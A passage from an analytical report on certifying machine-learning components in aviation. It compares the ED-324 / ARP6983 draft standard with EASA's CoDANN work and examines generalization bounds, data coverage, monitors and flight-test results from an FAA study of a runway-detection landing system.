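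Other evidence points to several sources for the committee's life cycle. Besides CoDANN I and the DEEL white paper, the sources that the committee's leaders cited in 2021 included the vehicle safety standard UL 4600, AMLAS (a University of York method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems), and the final report of AFE-87, an aerospace industry research project. The AFE-87 report's first author, David Redman, is now the committee's document editor, which is a closer personal link to the standard's text than any on record for Daedalean.

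Bezzecchi and colleagues say the standard drew on DEEL, AMLAS and UL 4600, and do not mention CoDANN. Bezzecchi was in the core team that defined the MLDL, so he was in a position to know. They call the draft's path "W-shaped" and similar to the one in EASA's guidance, but in their account, one V in EASA's version covers the system and the other covers learning, while the draft's first V covers learning and its second covers implementation.

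The shared steps are weak evidence that the committee's life cycle came from the W-shaped process. Details that a drafter could easily have left out would be better evidence, but these match poorly. The 2021 MLDL has no separate counterpart to the W's independent data and learning verification, and it includes implementation requirements that have no separate counterpart in the W. The committee probably took the W-shaped presentation from EASA, and so indirectly from EASA's work with Daedalean, while the underlying processes came from several places.

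### Reconciling the regulators

Bezzecchi and colleagues see little conflict between EASA's approach and the committee's, since both use learning assurance, the concept of a machine learning constituent and a W-shaped process. They are more concerned about the difference between EASA, which writes general guidance first, and the FAA, which prefers to learn from individual applications. For example, the FAA agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots.

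They want both regulators to recognize ED-324 / ARP6983 once it is published, as the regulators did with DO-178C. Until then, they suggest joint pilot projects, wider use of the existing US–EU safety agreement, and published positions on common applications. Companies should build modular machine-learning components that can satisfy the stricter regulator on each point. This would cost more at first, but probably less than certifying the same product twice.

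Regulators may not recognize the standard. EASA wants it to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems, to address constituents from end to end, and to arrive in time for EASA's own rules. The FAA has the more basic objection that the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. It expects applicants to supply evidence about the deployed system, including its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input. The W-shaped process's second round of testing, on the final hardware, would produce some of that evidence. The draft's constituent verification could too, if the published objectives require applicants to report measured results as well as the steps they followed.

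## Performance guarantees and safety limits in CoDANN and the draft standard

Developers cannot directly measure a deployed model's expected error, because it is an average over images that no aircraft has recorded yet. CoDANN I uses statistical learning theory to infer the expected error from the errors developers can measure on the images they have. The safety chapter of CoDANN II deals largely with the conditions that must hold for this inference to be valid.

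### From test results to expected error

The generalization gap is the difference between a model's error on the data used to assess it and its expected error on new data from the same distribution. Balduzzi and colleagues, who restate the argument of CoDANN I, give the typical guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error is below the measured error plus a margin ε. Here δ is an upper limit on the chance of drawing a dataset for which the margin fails.

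The simplest version applies to a finished model and a test set that played no part in choosing it. Score each image from 0 (right) to 1 (completely wrong), and let n be the number of independent test images. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

gap ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from Daedalean. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 0.016, so a model that got 2% of the test images wrong would have a true error rate below about 3.6%. Reducing the margin to 0.0001 would take about 265 million images, because a margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many images. At the landing system's six frames per second, that is about 12,000 hours of approaches with a runway in view.

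This formula is pessimistic for models that rarely fail. A model with no errors on 46,000 independent images would have an error rate below 0.0001 at the same 99% confidence. But it is hard for a vision network to make no errors on that many images.

The model also has to be final before anyone sees the test results. If a team tried 1,000 candidates on the same 10,000 images and kept the best, the margin would grow from 0.016 to about 0.025.

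Other bounds use model complexity and need no extra test data, but they are weak for neural networks. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one that guaranteed just over 5% accuracy on a standard image benchmark, where measured accuracy was 65%. They recommend getting numerical bounds from test data and using complexity mainly to check whether a network is too large for its training set.

### Video frames and changing conditions

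Frames a sixth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so they are not independent samples. In the landing system, errors stayed correlated for about three seconds (18 frames) on average. As a rough estimate, 10,000 consecutive frames therefore carry as much information as 550 independent ones, which increases the margin from 0.016 to about 0.07.

Even that is probably optimistic, because the calculation first subtracts each approach's average error and so misses any error that lasts for a whole approach, such as a consistent misreading of one runway. For such errors, the number of runways matters more than the number of frames, and Daedalean had data from only 14 airports.

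The bound also requires that flights encounter the same mix of conditions as the test set. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that once a model has stopped learning, it always gives the same answer to the same input, so its failure probability is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. An operator that flies mostly to airports with parallel runways could therefore see more failures than another operator with identical software.

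### Covering the operational design domain

CoDANN II requires both the development data and the images seen in flight to come from the function's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is intended to operate. For the landing system, these conditions include a glide slope between 2.5° and 8°, visibility above 4 km and the sun at least 5° above the horizon. Developers list such parameters, add properties of the images such as brightness and contrast, and check that the datasets cover them in the right proportions.

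A list can leave out things nobody thought to include. Cima and colleagues describe an aircraft-detection network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included a helicopter whose rotor sits on a cone-shaped part. They suggest supplementing the list with methods that compress each image into a few numbers and then compare the compressed datasets. If these differ, the original images must differ, but a match is much weaker evidence that the originals are alike.

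In the FAA study, Balduzzi and colleagues divided each of the three position parameters into ten intervals, which gave 1,000 boxes, and found images in about 70% of them. Many of the empty boxes represented situations too dangerous to fly for data collection, such as an approach that is steep and far off to one side. Dividing all six position and attitude parameters the same way would give a million boxes, several times the number of images. They concluded that the data was not complete enough and lacked bad weather, desert surroundings and very wide runways.

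### Results on new runways

The study gives example results after 275 rounds of training. The table covers one of the network's outputs, the height in the image of the point where the runway's sidelines would meet. The last column gives the share of errors within the network's predicted standard deviation, and this share should be about 68%.

| Images kept out of training | Median error (pixels) | 95th percentile (pixels) | Within predicted deviation |
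|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 1.6 | 16.8 | 73% |
| Whole approaches, Buochs | 1.0 | 15.9 | 81% |
| Whole approaches, Florida | 1.3 | 6.4 | 54% |
| Whole approaches, Brno | 6.2 | 52.8 | 23% |
| Whole runways | 16.8 | 292.4 | 23% |

On runways that were not in its training data, the network's median error was about ten times as large as on random images, and the network was badly overconfident. Balduzzi and colleagues say it had memorized some aspects of the training runways and needed more data, a simpler design or more varied training images.

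They also derived a formal guarantee from a different bound than the one above. It assumes that errors divided by the predicted uncertainty follow a normal distribution, and it limits the average error to within about 0.03 standard deviations of the measured value. Because the project had no test set, they used validation data and assumed a million images. The six validation sets held about 2,000 images each, or 12,000 in total, for which the same formula gives a margin of about 0.26. They also excluded one runway with biased errors because it would have skewed a later simulation.

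CoDANN calls the assumed million images optimistic, and the result is best read as a demonstration of the method. The normal distribution also fitted worst at the extremes, which matter most for safety. But collecting a million images would be affordable for a real product. CoDANN estimates that it would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view and about six weeks of work by 20 annotators.

### Monitoring for unfamiliar inputs

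No bound covers an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the data for which developers established the model's performance. CoDANN therefore proposes a monitor that detects such inputs and withholds the output. The landing system's design has two monitors. The first is ordinary software that checks image quality and whether the aircraft is roughly where the system is meant to work. The second rejects an image when the outputs of the network's four copies have high uncertainty or differ too much.

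Balduzzi and colleagues tested the second monitor on images that the runway detector had wrongly picked out in flight, and they report 98.6% precision and 96.4% recall. Judging by how the two figures change with the threshold, the monitor wrongly rejected about 3.6% of good images, and about 1.4% of the images it accepted contained no runway.

That is a good result, but the test covered only one kind of unfamiliar input, and the team appears to have chosen the threshold on the same data. The monitor also depends on the network's uncertainty estimates, which were much too low on new runways, so it may miss some of the cases where the network does worst.

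The position check has a different weakness. It takes a rough position from another system, such as satellite navigation, but one aim of the project was to find out whether the camera could serve as a backup when GPS fails.

### Filtering over time

The landing system uses a tracker to follow the runway from frame to frame, rather than relying on single frames. A Kalman filter combines each new position estimate with a prediction from the aircraft's earlier movement, giving less weight to uncertain estimates.

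Combining the detector with a tracker works very well if the detector's errors are independent. Suppose the detector misses the runway in 10% of frames and the tracker stops after five misses in a row. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a 1.6% chance of losing the runway at some point in five minutes. If the tracker stops only after ten misses in a row, the chance falls to about 1.6 in 10 million.

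But sun glare can hide a runway for several seconds. If misses lasted as long as the geometry errors, a single miss would cover about 18 frames and exceed either limit. The team's simulations of the Kalman filter also assumed independent errors. The filter removed the large outliers in these simulations, which covered two sample approaches with up to 20 runs of each. The team acknowledges that a complete analysis would have to include the correlation between errors and many more approaches.

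### The Florida flights

Daedalean flew the system on 31 March 2021 in a Cessna 182, with two FAA observers on board. The out-of-distribution monitor was off because it wasn't finished, and the onboard computer was so slow that the runway detector ran only once every 1.4 seconds.

On the first approach, the guidance stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track most of the way. The system also worked on some approaches to runways that were new to it, and with the sun shining into the camera. AVweb (2022) described the system's performance in the tests as robust.

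The system lost the runway for a few seconds in hard turns, and on some approaches it gave no guidance because it could not choose between several parallel runways. A wrong runway width in the database caused small errors in its distances and heights. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges. In the evening, it did not detect a runway that the FAA pilots could see.

The number of approaches is unclear. Balduzzi and colleagues count 18 in their summary, but their main text describes eight on the first flight and ten on the second, plus a final landing on each, for a total of 20. The appendix also lists 20, so the summary probably leaves out the final landings. But the appendix has 11 on the first flight and nine on the second, while the main text has nine and 11, including the final landings. Some of the runway labels also differ.

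The accounts of the failures don't fully agree either. According to the main text, the system performed well on every approach to runway 12R at Vero Beach, a runway it had never seen. But according to the appendix, the system tracked something outside the runway on two of those approaches and gave erroneous guidance on at least the first. The team says a later version with the monitor easily recognizes this situation. The appendix notes a problem on at least eight of the 20 approaches.

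Even if all twenty approaches had gone perfectly, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 14%, at 95% confidence.

### Failure conditions and assurance levels

Balduzzi and colleagues listed the ways each function could fail. They also drew fault trees, which are diagrams of a failure's causes, for two failures they had seen in flight: loss of guidance without a warning and wrong guidance without a warning. Causes of wrong guidance include a wrong runway width in the database, a pilot selecting the wrong runway, and the system locking onto something that isn't a runway. The trees have no probabilities, so they don't connect the network's measured error to a failure rate for the whole system.

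The assurance levels the team assigned depend heavily on whether a pilot is there to notice.

| Function | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the runway | DAL D | DAL D |
| Guiding the landing | DAL C | DAL A |
| Monitoring the system | DAL C | DAL A |

In clear daylight, a pilot can notice wrong guidance and correct the approach. Without a pilot, wrong guidance could cause the aircraft to hit the ground unless an independent system cross-checks it.

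Some engineers would rely mainly on such a check, pairing a complex function that has less assurance with a trusted monitor that can switch to a simple backup. Cima and colleagues accept this design where it is possible but doubt that it often is. Their example is an automatic taxiing system whose monitor stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it straying too far, or if a conventional vision program disagrees with the network. Stopping is simple, but it may not be safe on a runway. A monitor that must recognize runways or other aircraft may also need to be as complex as the network it checks.

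### The limits in the draft standard

Draft 7 of ED-324 / ARP6983 excludes the hardest of these cases. Developers still begin with a hazard analysis, but they cannot use the document if the result is above DAL C, or above AL 3 or SWAL 2 on the two scales for ground systems. In their August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE explain that these limits protect against the uncertainties of a new technology and keep that risk out of products. They call the overall approach incremental and cautious.

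The committee says it also restricted the first issue to offline supervised learning in order to limit risk. The restriction suits CoDANN's statistical argument, because test results apply only to the model that developers tested. Below the ceiling, the number of objectives and the evidence required depend on how serious a failure would be.

The DAL C ceiling allows the landing system as a pilot aid but excludes the autonomous version in the FAA study and Daedalean's planned DAL B emergency landing function. Because the ceiling limits the assurance level rather than the severity of a failure, some functions whose failure could destroy a small general-aviation aircraft may still be in scope.

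The FAA study seems to justify the caution. It was an unusually open attempt to apply the full argument, but it still lacked a test set, complete data and a treatment of correlated errors. However, limiting the assurance level doesn't strengthen the evidence for systems within that limit, and guidance at DAL C still needs a way to decide how much error is acceptable.

The committee's slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", but don't specify where the thresholds come from. They also describe a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which is how engineers usually think about software. The two statements are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its thresholds, but then whether a model counts as correct depends largely on how developers set them.

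### From safety targets to model metrics

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, argues that existing guidance doesn't explain how to set safety limits. In aviation, hardware has a maximum failure probability, but software deliberately has none and relies on rigorous development instead. He expects regulators to require both a maximum failure probability and rigorous development for machine-learning components.

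Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Losing the warning is a minor failure, which may happen at most once per 1,000 flight hours. He divides this limit among the parts of the system, allows for two signs on an average flight, and gets a limit of 2 in 10,000 for the machine-learning component. The component has 12 images in which to find the sign, and it confirms a detection once it has found the sign in enough of them.

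The acceptable miss rate per image depends on how errors cluster. Suppose, for illustration, that the network must detect the sign in at least six of the 12 images. If misses are independent, it can miss the sign in about 12% of images and still meet the limit. If all 12 images tend to fail together, because of glare or a dirty lens, it can miss the sign in only 0.02%. The requirement is about 600 times stricter in the second case, so an applicant and a regulator would have to agree on how errors cluster before a threshold for the network would be useful.
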